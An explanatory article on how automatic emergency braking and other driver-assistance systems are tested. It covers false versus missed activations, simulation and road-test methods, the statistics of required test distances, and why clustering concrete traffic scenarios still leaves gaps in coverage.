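# Why driver-assistance tests cannot cover every traffic situation, and how clustering scenarios reduces their number

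## What do driver-assistance tests have to show, and how are they run?

A driver-assistance system warns the driver, brakes or steers, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Carmakers and their suppliers test these systems in computer simulation, on laboratory benches, on closed tracks and on public roads, and regulators and rating bodies add tests of their own. Nobody can test every traffic situation a car may meet, so test engineers have to choose. One way is clustering, which means sorting recorded or simulated situations into groups of similar ones and running one or a few tests for each group. Whether those tests can represent all the situations depends on what they have to show.

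Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a convenient example because it has a narrow function. A camera, a radar or both measure the position and speed of whatever is ahead, and the software brakes the car when it calculates that a collision is imminent. AEB is now standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) cites an insurance-industry study in which cars with AEB and a collision warning had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

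### Braking when needed, and at no other time

A test programme for AEB has to show that the system brakes when a collision would otherwise follow, and that it almost never brakes hard when there is no danger. Engineers call unwanted braking a false activation, or false positive, and a failure to brake before a real collision a missed activation, or false negative.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), due to apply to new cars from September 2029, tests for both failure to brake and needless braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) requires a car approaching a stationary dummy car at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h to warn the driver and then stop without touching it, with no braking by the driver. To test for needless braking, the car is driven at 80 km/h over a steel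 plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two parked dummy cars 4.5 m apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver.

Both errors depend on when the system acts, and AEB systems commonly time that moment by time-to-collision (TTC). Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026), a rulebook of the European car-safety rating body, defines TTC as the time left before the tested car strikes the target if both keep their present speeds:

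TTC = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

A car at 100 km/h that is 20 m behind another at 80 km/h closes the gap at 5.6 m/s, so its time to collision (TTC) is 3.6 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the usual trigger at a TTC of 1 to 2 s.

Raising the threshold from 1 s to 2 s makes the system brake earlier and prevent more collisions, including some at higher speeds. The system also brakes more often when no collision would have happened, because the car ahead may turn off or the pedestrian may stop in the extra second. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) gives this as the reason for an upper limit on the TTC at which the system may brake, for example 2 s. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), the system also brakes only once the distance to the predicted crash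 has shrunk to the car's stopping distance, the last moment at which braking can still prevent the crash.

The faster a car is going, the harder it is for a system to brake in time without overriding a driver who intends to steer around the obstacle. A car at speed v that decelerates at a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it must start braking for a stationary obstacle before the time to collision (TTC) falls below v/2a. With a = 9 m/s², roughly the best a car can do on dry asphalt, the last chance to brake comes at a TTC of 0.8 s at 50 km/h, 1.5 s at 100 km/h and 2.0 s at 130 km/h. Swerving 1 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.6 s at any speed. At 100 km/h there is therefore nearly a second in which it is too late to stop but an alert driver can still steer around the obstacle. A system that must stop in time has to brake before that second begins, when the driver may still intend to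 steer.

When NHTSA consulted on its 2024 rule, Porsche objected that if a car braked for pedestrians who stand only slightly in its path, customers would often take this for a false activation. Mitsubishi raised the case of a pedestrian who is about to jaywalk, notices the car and stops. NHTSA answered that cars already on sale could do what it asked, since four of six 2023 models avoided the pedestrian dummies up to the top test speeds in almost all scenarios. That result shows that the braking is possible, but not how often the same cars brake unnecessarily on the road. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 and asked for data on false-positive braking.

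*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for automated vehicles and gives current figures for the trade-off between missed collisions and needless braking. In trials with crossing traffic, the method missed 24.2% of the 34,663 avoidable collisions and commanded braking in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.12%. Its designers chose this balance because they expect the main driving system to deal with most crossings first. The 1.12% will not carry over directly to the road, because the trials had about one avoidable collision for every two harmless crossings, unlike ordinary traffic. As a rough guide to scale, a driver who met ten such crossings a day would have a needless emergency stop about every nine days at that rate.

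The trials with a braking car ahead went far better on missed activations, with 75 out of 140,292. But they included only 18 harmless cases, 4 of which led to false commands, and 18 is far too few to estimate a rate. Dangerous situations, however many are tested, measure only missed braking, so a test programme also needs a great many harmless ones to measure false activation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how hard AEB brakes. Full braking at the last second is frightening and may cause the driver behind to run into the car, so makers tune AEB for extremely few false activations and accept more missed ones. They propose braking gently and early, as soon as the following distance becomes unsafe, so that a mistaken intervention does little harm. They work for Mobileye, which supplies such systems, and their estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear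 crashes is a projection. Still, they seem right that the harder a system brakes, the fewer false activations its testers can accept.

They also show that TTC does not reflect the danger of following closely. A car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s closes at 1 cm per second, so a system with a 2 s TTC threshold would not brake until the gap was 2 cm. If the front car braked suddenly, the system would almost certainly act too late. The US standard has a separate test for close following, in which both cars travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart, and the front one then brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g.

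### From a model to the public road

Engineers run such tests in several settings, which differ in how much of the car and its surroundings is real.

| Method | Real | Simulated | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Only the logic of the function, as a mathematical model | Sensors, car, road, traffic | Can be faster than real time |
| Software-in-the-loop (SiL) | The actual software, on an ordinary computer | Sensors, car, road, traffic | Can be faster than real time |
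| Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) | The control unit with its software | Sensor signals, car, road, traffic | Real time |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, for instance on rollers | Road and traffic | Real time |
| Proving ground | Car, sensors, track surface | Other road users, as soft dummies | Real time |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Real time |

The speed of the tests limits how many situations a team can cover. A software-in-the-loop (SiL) test needs no special equipment, so a company can run many copies in parallel. The speed of each copy depends on what the simulator has to produce. A list of objects with positions and speeds takes little computing, while artificial camera images can make a run slower than real time. A hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) test has to run in real time, because the control unit runs on its own clock and needs each signal at the right moment.

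*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) compares three of these methods. In the SiL version, the controller sends its commands to a driving simulator, whose physics model computes how the car moves. In the vehicle-in-the-loop version, the commands travel through the data network of a physical car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car's measured motion then goes back to the simulator. This version gives by far the most realistic vehicle response of the three but takes the most time and money. The paper uses "model-in-the-loop" more narrowly than the table does, for a test of the image-recognition model alone along a fixed path. The term's meaning varies in this way across the literature.

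Euro NCAP tests real cars on a proving ground, with soft, standardised targets in place of other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The track must be dry, the wind below 10 m/s and the daylight free of strong shadows, and the instruments record speed to 0.1 km/h and position to 3 cm. These controls make runs repeatable but exclude most weather and cluttered surroundings. Track testing is also expensive. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017) reports practitioners' accounts of driving robots and soft targets, and of carmakers that simulate first and keep track time to a minimum.

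Tests on public roads can produce situations that nobody thought to stage. However, testers cannot choose or repeat these situations, and dangerous ones are so rare that test cars must drive enormous distances to encounter them.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all the companies combined several of these test settings and returned to simulation when the software or the scenarios changed. One interviewee explained that simulation may be enough to test some functional behaviour but cannot expose hardware failures or delays. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common any practice is, but they show that the companies treat the settings as complements.

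### Replaying a drive, or letting the scene respond

Tests also differ in whether the system's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, engineers feed a recorded drive into the software and note what it would have done, but its commands do not affect the recording. If the software commands full braking, the next images still show the road as the original car saw it, at the original driver's speed, so the input no longer matches the software's behaviour.

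In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a physical car carries out the command, and the gap to the vehicle ahead changes accordingly. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) describes HiL benches as using mathematical models that replace the surroundings and compute the effect of each action, so the bench can also respond to later actions.

Open-loop replay works well for finding false activations. A team can run a new software version over thousands of hours of uneventful recorded driving, count the braking commands, and check each one against what really happened. Finding out whether braking would have prevented a crash requires a closed-loop test, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened after the car braked.

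### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

Engineers need a way to describe the situations a test covers. A scene is the road, the road users, and their positions and speeds at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system has to work. For automatic emergency braking (AEB) under the US standard, these conditions include forward speeds above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h towards a vehicle ahead, or below 73 km/h towards a pedestrian.

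*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail, because no single level suits every step of a development project. Experts looking for hazards need plain language, engineers writing requirements need ranges of values, and a test bench can run only exact values.

At the functional level, engineers describe a cut-in with a sentence, such as "On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car pulls out of the right lane into the gap in front of the tested car." At the logical level, they replace the words with parameters and give each a range. At the concrete level, they choose one value for each parameter.

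| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 50 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 30 to 120 km/h, always below the tested car's | 80 km/h |
| Gap as it enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s | 4 s |

In Menzel and colleagues' scheme, a logical scenario can contain conditions like the one in the second row, as well as correlations and the probability of each value occurring in traffic.

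A concrete scenario becomes a test case when engineers add the expected behaviour and the test equipment. In the cut-in above, the TTC is 3.6 s as the other car enters the lane. If neither driver reacts, the TTC falls to 2 s and the gap to 11 m after 1.6 s. A reasonable expectation is that the system warns the driver, then brakes, and the cars do not touch. If the other car instead drives at 99 km/h and nothing else changes, the TTC is 72 s and the system is expected to do nothing.

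Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario yields any number of concrete ones. Menzel and colleagues point to established methods for picking representative values, such as testing at the boundaries of a range, but note that these methods don't show how to determine meaningful test coverage, which is how much of the relevant traffic the chosen tests represent.

### What changes when a driver is present

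Much of the literature on these methods, including Menzel and colleagues' paper, deals with automated driving, in which the system does the driving. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) reports that AEB counts as limited to warnings and momentary assistance under the levels of automation set by the engineering body SAE International. Menzel and colleagues wrote that makers prove the safety of driver assistance by driving many test kilometres, and they proposed scenarios as the alternative for higher levels of automation, where that proof would cost too much. The methods and the three levels of scenario also apply to driver assistance, but the behaviour expected of the system is different.

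If a driver-assistance system fails to activate, the driver may still brake, and if not, the crash is the one that would have happened without the system. An automated car has no driver to fall back on, so its testers care most about what it fails to handle. A false activation of AEB creates a new danger, against the will of a driver who was in control. According to session extracts in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), a French delegate told a UN working party on vehicle rules in September 2025 that the country's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of unwanted braking. The carmakers' representative replied that drivers can suppress it by pressing the accelerator. They can, but this requires a quick and unnatural response from someone whose car has just braked without warning.

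Some tests also include the driver's reaction. When the US standard tests braking with the driver's help, the tester presses the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, and the speeds go up to 100 km/h instead of 80. The standard fixes this reaction, but real drivers vary. Two cars may approach a stopped van at the same speed and distance, while one driver has already checked the mirror and is about to change lanes and the other is looking at a phone. Hard braking would be a nuisance in the first car and might save a life in the second.

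## How far would test cars have to drive on public roads?

The most direct way to measure missed braking and false activations is to drive on public roads and count them. The distance required can be calculated from how rare these events are.

### The zero-event rule

Suppose an event, such as a false activation, happens on average r times per kilometre, and every kilometre carries the same small chance of it. A car then gets through one kilometre without the event with probability 1 − r, and through n kilometres with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, testers need a distance at which a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

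e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3/r

If a fleet drives 3/r kilometres without a given event, there is 95% confidence that the event happens less than r times per kilometre. If the limit were one false activation per million kilometres (an illustrative figure, not an official one), the fleet would have to drive 3 million kilometres without a false activation. That would take twenty cars 300 days at 500 km a day each.

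A false activation along the way does not settle the matter against the system, but it lengthens the test. The same reasoning, with the Poisson distribution for the number of events, gives these distances:

| False activations during the test | Distance needed to show fewer than one per million km | How far below the limit the true rate must be for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 4.3 times |
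| 1 | 4.7 million km | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 10.5 million km | 1.9 times |

A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run, so it will almost always fail a test of this kind. A maker can reduce the test distance by building in a larger safety margin.

The rule also holds only if the test kilometres resemble the ones customers will drive. If 1% of customers' driving is on snow and the test matches that share, 3 million kilometres include 30,000 on snow. Even if no false activations occur on snow, the test rules out only rates above one per 10,000 km there, so an excellent overall average can leave little evidence about any single condition.

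### The sum for fatal crashes

Fatal crashes happen far less often than any plausible limit would allow false braking. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 148 million km. A fully automated car would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

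That is their most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. They also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its own failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. Here are their results in kilometres, for three kinds of failure:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
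|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 443 million | 6.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 14 billion | 200 million | 80 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 18 billion | 260 million | 105 million |

The 14 billion kilometres is the distance in which 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. A count of x deaths varies randomly by about √x, so estimating the rate to within ±20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. The required distance grows quickly as the fleet's death rate approaches the human rate. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 346 billion kilometres (215 billion miles).

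Kalra and Paddock chose their assumptions to keep the distances low. They treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and would keep changing during a long test.

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites an earlier version of the argument by two German engineers, Wachenfeld and Winner. German police recorded 3,375 fatal crashes in 709 billion km of driving in 2012, or one per 210 million km. Wachenfeld and Winner calculated how long a test drive would have to be for an automated car about twice as safe as the average to pass half the time, with a 5% risk of passing a car that was no safer than average. They arrived at 2.1 billion km, ten times the average distance between fatal crashes. The car would probably have about five fatal crashes over that distance.

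On German motorways, human drivers cover 662 million km between fatal crashes, so the same test for a motorway system takes 6.62 billion km. Motorways are easier to drive on than city streets, but the test is longer because human drivers have far fewer fatal crashes per kilometre there. Wachenfeld and Winner call their assumptions freely chosen and the exercise theoretical. A different error risk or safety margin would change the total by a factor of several, but it would still be far more than any test fleet could drive.

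### Why new software restarts the count

The zero-event rule assumes that the rate r stays constant. A software change may alter r, so the kilometres driven with the old version may not apply to the new one. If a company releases a new version every three months, Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars cover about 9 million km with each version. If nobody dies over that distance, the company can rule out only death rates more than about 50 times the human one.

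Discarding all earlier test results after every small correction would be excessive. Wachenfeld and Winner suggest that a function that has already been released can keep its approval if it is used in the same way as before, so that only the new part needs testing. This works if engineers can show that a change affects only one part of the system. That is harder to show for a neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples), because retraining it to handle one situation may change how it responds to others.

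Replaying stored drives open-loop recovers some of the lost distance. For false activations, it is nearly as good as driving the route again if the new car has the same sensors, but it does not help with crashes.

Wachenfeld and Winner use the term "approval trap" for the situation in which a driverless car may well be safer than the cars on the road but cannot get approval because nobody can afford to prove it. In current practice, test drivers show that they can control a car in a set of example situations, and testers assume that anyone with a driving licence would cope with the rest. Testers cannot assume this for a car without a driver, so a few examples no longer stand for all the other situations. The maker could try to prove safety by the distance driven instead, but that is prohibitively expensive.

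They saw three ways to reduce the test driving needed on public roads. Makers could introduce automation in steps, use field experience and statistics to reduce the number of test cases, and move part of the testing off public roads. They expected some road driving to remain, because somebody has to check the simulations against reality.

### What road tests can measure for driver assistance

For driver assistance, carmakers do rely on test distance. According to Wachenfeld and Winner, Mercedes-Benz covered 36 million test kilometres before releasing its 2009 E-Class, and validating a single driver-assistance system can take up to 2 million. Each programme needs prototypes, drivers, and staff to evaluate the recordings. Running more cars in parallel saves time, but every extra prototype costs money, and carmakers face these costs again with each new function and model variant.

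In test drives of an emergency braking system, the milder first stage intervened once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, so 2 million km would produce about 20 to 40 interventions. The stronger second stage never intervened. By the zero-event rule, 2 million km without strong braking put the rate of false strong braking below 1.5 per million km. This bound is close to the illustrative limit above, which a maker could reach by driving another million km without strong braking.

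The same clean record contains no evidence that strong braking prevents crashes, because no situation required it. Suppose AEB halved all reported road injuries, which is a generous assumption because it acts on only some kinds of crash. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting the difference would still take roughly 26 million km of driving, over which only a handful of injuries would be expected.

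Test drivers make real emergencies even rarer. They are paid to watch the road and usually brake before the system does, so engineers seldom see how it would perform for a customer looking at a phone. When the system does brake and the car stops in time, nobody can observe what the driver would have done half a second later, so whether the system prevented a collision is a guess.

Engineers therefore have to infer the benefit. They can rebuild a recorded near miss in simulation and run it again with the system switched off and a modelled driver at the wheel, but the result depends on the driver model. After sale, they can compare the crash records of cars with and without the system, as insurance-industry researchers have done for front-to-rear crashes. These comparisons use real crashes and real drivers, but people who buy the better-equipped car may differ from other drivers, and the results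 come too late for the release decision.

### What the largest fleets have logged

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's automated cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Customers have since driven far more, mostly with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but that the driver must supervise. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Hits Huge Milestone With 7 Billion Miles Driven* (2025) puts the total at the end of 2025 above 7 billion miles, 2.5 billion of them on city roads. By May 2026 the total had passed 10 billion miles (16 billion km), according to the motoring site Carscoops. That is more than the 14 billion km that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%.

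AEB has an even larger driving record. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of the supervised system, North American customers manually drove about 25 billion miles (40 billion km) in 2025 in cars with AEB and related features. At that pace, the fleet covers the 3 million km of the illustrative false-braking test in about 40 minutes.

Distance therefore no longer limits how well a manufacturer with millions of connected cars can count false activations, but it still has to decide which activations were false. Tesla reports 74 to 84% fewer AEB activations per mile when the supervised system is driving than when people are, and takes this to mean fewer imminent collisions. The rate would also fall if the system avoided places that provoke needless braking. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla warns that its figures control for the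 type of road but not for weather, traffic density or time of day.

The 10 billion miles were also driven by a driver and a system together, over several years of changing software, so they cannot show how safely the system would drive alone. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar urban conditions. Part of that gap may arise because operators of driverless cars must report contacts so light that a human driver would never call the police.

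Driverless taxis give clearer evidence because no driver can step in. By June 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without anyone at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's most favourable case. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This 95% reduction implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of some 50 million of these miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

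This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, and it shows that collecting enough kilometres is possible. But Waymo collected them with paying passengers on board, so the mileage could confirm the decision to start the service only after the service had started.

For false activations, the large fleets come closer to fully meeting the objection. Before release, a maker can run a new version in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it computes commands without carrying them out, and collect millions of kilometres of driving. For crashes, the fleets can provide the proof only after release, when customers and the people around them bear the risk. This is one reason some approval rules now require makers to keep monitoring cars after sale.

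Tesla's application in Europe shows how little a test fleet can establish on its own. Its engineers had driven 793,000 miles (1.3 million km) in eight European countries with the supervised system, without a collision that the company attributed to it. Under the zero-event rule, this gives an upper bound of one collision per 264,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles, so the European record could not by itself show that the system was as safe as that driver. For further evidence, Tesla relied on its North American customers' mileage, but the mix of traffic differs there. Manually driven Teslas cover 17% of their distance in Europe on main roads other than motorways, against 10% in North America.

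## How many different traffic situations are there to test?

Engineers who simulate concrete scenarios do not have to wait for rare events to happen on the road, but they must decide how many combinations of parameter values to run.

### The size of the grid

The cut-in in the first section had four parameters. A fuller description would add the friction and curvature of the road, the rain, the height of the sun, the colour of the other car and anything else that may affect the sensors or the brakes. Suppose an engineer settles on 15 parameters and picks five values for each. The grid of all combinations then contains

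5¹⁵ = 30,517,578,125

concrete scenarios, about 30.5 billion. At 10 seconds each, a hardware-in-the-loop bench would need about 9,700 years. A thousand software-in-the-loop simulators, each ten times faster than real time, would finish in about a year, and that covers one logical scenario and one version of the software.

Small changes to the grid have large effects:

| Grid | Concrete scenarios | Time on one bench |
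|---|---|---|
| 15 parameters, 5 values each | 30.5 billion | 9,700 years |
| A sixth value for every parameter | 470 billion | 149,000 years |
| One more road user, with 4 parameters of its own | 19 trillion | 6 million years |
| Half the step width, so 9 values instead of 5 | 206 trillion | 65 million years |

Many of these combinations are impossible or uninteresting, but removing 99% of the original grid would still leave 97 years of testing on the bench.

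Fifteen parameters is also a modest number. *Collection and classification of influence parameters for safety effectiveness of ADAS* (Guo, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) lists 94 parameters that can affect how well a driver-assistance system works, drawn from the literature, rating protocols, accident data, reports from automated test cars and a survey of 25 experts. The earlier test studies it cites varied between three and eight parameters; one on AEB used distance, relative speed, temperature, humidity, weather event and visibility. With only two values each, the 94 parameters would give about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations. Many of them will not matter in a given scenario, but someone has to establish which ones.

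Other road users can also behave in different ways from the same starting point. *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024) simulated how recorded traffic scenes might continue, assigning one of six behaviour models to each road user. An average scene had 11 road users, which gives 6¹¹, or about 360 million, possible assignments, too many to simulate even for one scene. The study ran all 7,776 combinations for a scene with five road users, compared them with random samples, and settled on 385 runs per scene. A random sample of that size gives a fair picture of the usual outcomes, but it has about a two-in-three chance of missing an outcome that arises in only one combination in a thousand.

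### How many scenarios would be enough?

Nobody proposes to run the full grid, so engineers need another way to decide how many runs are enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) converts the distance that a statistical road test would require, discussed in the previous section, into a number of scenarios. It then estimates how many scenarios a company could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one.

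Test distance can be converted into a number of scenarios, as in this example with invented figures for how often scenarios occur and how long they last. If a car on a German motorway met one relevant scenario every 10 km, the 6.62 billion km that Wachenfeld and Winner calculated for a motorway system would contain 662 million scenarios. At 10 seconds each, simulating them in real time would take 210 years, or 77 days on a thousand simulators. If relevant scenarios came every kilometre, there would be ten times as many to simulate.

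A factor of ten is small compared with the figures for the grid, because the required number depends on how often things happen in traffic, not on how many combinations exist. Such a test therefore repeats common situations many times and will probably miss any combination too rare to occur in 6.62 billion km. The result can replace a road test only if the scenarios occur in the same proportions as in traffic and the simulator computes the right outcomes. Amersbach and Winner list representative scenario catalogues and good enough sensor models among the unsolved problems, and they consider it crucial that everyone involved accepts the coverage criterion.

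They expected other methods to close the remaining gap. One of these is to test the parts of the driving function separately. Amersbach calculated in his dissertation, *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), that this could cut the number of test cases by up to a factor of 100. He left it to later research to determine the minimum coverage a test programme needs and how finely to divide a continuous parameter.

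### What a grid misses between its points

Whether a test finds anything can depend on the step width. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, 36 m from the point where a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian starts 3 m to the side of the car's path, which is 1.8 m wide, and the engineer tests pedestrian speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s. Without braking, the car arrives after 2.6 s. At 1 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the path just after the whole car has passed. At 2 m/s, the pedestrian has covered 5.2 m when the car arrives and has just left the path on the far side. At the higher speeds, the pedestrian clears the path even earlier.

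None of the five runs ends in a collision, whether or not AEB works. Yet without AEB, the car would hit anyone crossing at 1.2 to 1.8 m/s, a normal to brisk walk. The failure region, the part of the parameter space in which the tested system fails, could cover that whole speed range without the grid revealing it.

Here the engineer would notice the problem and time the pedestrian to meet the car, but with 15 interacting parameters, such bands are much harder to see. Testing the ends of each range does not help here either, since both 1 m/s and 5 m/s are harmless. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) report in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that failures are more likely at boundaries, but they mean the boundaries of suitably chosen blocks of values. In the example, the useful boundaries are at about 1.2 and 1.8 m/s, and the engineer has to understand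 the scenario to find them.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, point out that dividing a continuous range into separate values always leaves gaps that may hide safety violations. To infer what happens in these gaps, engineers usually assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a parameter changes the outcome only slightly. This is reasonable for braking distance on a given surface but much less safe for object-recognition software, because a tiny change in an image can change a learned classifier's output.

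The assumption can fail even in fairly simple systems. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (2023) describes simulated tests of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Two experts helped sort the parameter values into equivalence classes, ranges within which the system should behave the same way. In some scenarios, values from the same class led to different behaviour. The researchers tested one implementation of one function and warn against generalising, but they expect industry to face similar difficulties. Defining reliable classes is unlikely to be easier for a system that has to classify pedestrians as well as control speed.

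An engineer can also concentrate the test values in the ranges most common in real traffic instead of spacing them evenly, which makes the runs more like everyday driving. However, according to Neurohr and colleagues, this method relies on frequent scenarios also being the relevant ones, and it may discard an unlikely but critical combination.

### When parameters replace a recorded drive

Choosing the parameters already simplifies the traffic. A real driver who cuts in may brake halfway and then speed up again. A logical scenario reduces this manoeuvre to a few numbers, such as an initial speed and a sideways speed, and holds them constant.

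de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much this matters. They took three scenario types from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane to reveal a slower one, and a car braking ahead. From drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, they selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 braking manoeuvres. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so they ran each scenario ten times, with the following distance shrinking from 2 s of driving time to 0.2 s. They simulated four models of a careful driver, first against the recorded movements and then against several parameterised versions of them. A run could fail in three ways: a collision, a time-to-collision below 1 s, or a situation that required nearly all the available braking.

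They scored each parameterised version by how well its failures matched those of the recorded one. Recall is the share of the original failures that the simplified version reproduces, precision is the share of its own failures that are genuine, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Suppose 100 recorded scenarios fail, and the parameterised versions reproduce 60 of these failures and add 20 new ones. Recall is then 60%, precision is 75%, and F1 is 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match.

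The simplifications changed the results differently for each scenario type. Treating a cut-in as instantaneous generally created failures that the recordings did not have, because the tested car had less time to react. For a car braking ahead, the regulation's version with constant deceleration generally missed many real failures. In cut-outs, treating the lane change as instantaneous missed so many failures of the two more anticipatory driver models that F1 fell almost to zero. Those two models had only 21 and 23 collisions in 8,190 runs, so a few differing runs strongly affect their F1 scores.

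A high score can also mean little. One driver model, which brakes only when the time-to-collision falls below a threshold, failed the time-to-collision criterion in all but one of the 4,820 runs with a braking car ahead. Every parameterised version scored a perfect 1 in this case, but almost any version would have.

More faithful versions existed. For cut-ins, four or five parameters that an algorithm extracted from the recorded movements generally worked best, and for braking cars five did. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require makers to justify their choice of parameters for the system, scenario type and criterion. They add that looking at recall alone might be enough for safety but would lead to a conservative design. Such a design would be hard to accept for AEB, because if developers make it brake earlier to pass tests it fails only because of the simplification,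 drivers will get more false activations.

Making a scenario more realistic by adding parameters again produces too many tests. With five values per parameter, going from three parameters to five raises the number of runs from 125 to 3,125. More parameters also make it harder to estimate from recordings how likely each combination is. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) therefore start with a full description, in which a vehicle's speed is a long series of values, and compress it mathematically to the few numbers that capture most of the variation. They choose how many numbers to keep by measuring how much the generated scenarios, as a set, differ from the observed ones.

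### Types of situation that nobody has listed

Besides the untested values within known scenario types, there are types that nobody has put on the list. Running more simulations of known types, such as cut-ins, does not reveal missing ones, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. The safety standard ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction. According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022), it aims to reduce both the unsafe scenarios that developers know about and those that they do not.

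Neither experts nor recorded data, the usual sources of scenario types, can guarantee a complete list. Experts forget things and cannot think through all the combinations. Recorded data contain only what happened where and when somebody was recording. Neurohr and colleagues add that even a complete list can go out of date, as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, or drivers start to behave differently around automated cars. Some researchers describe recordings with a fixed set of tags and measure how well the data cover those tags. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) objects that this method relies on expert knowledge and cannot detect scenarios that the tags do not describe.

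Hauer and colleagues instead ask how long a team would have to record before a missing type would probably have turned up. They use the coupon collector's problem, which takes its name from collecting a full set of coupons or football stickers that come one at a time at random. Each recorded scenario is a draw, and each scenario type i has a probability pᵢ. The average number of draws needed to see every type at least once is

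E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

Here e^(−pᵢx) is the chance that type i is still missing after about x draws. The product is the chance that no type is missing, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one is. Adding this up over all x gives the average number of draws needed to find every type.

If three types of situation make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the recordings, the formula gives an average of 11 recordings to see all three, barely more than the average of 10 needed to see the rarest type alone. For a 95% chance of seeing all three, a team needs 29 recordings.

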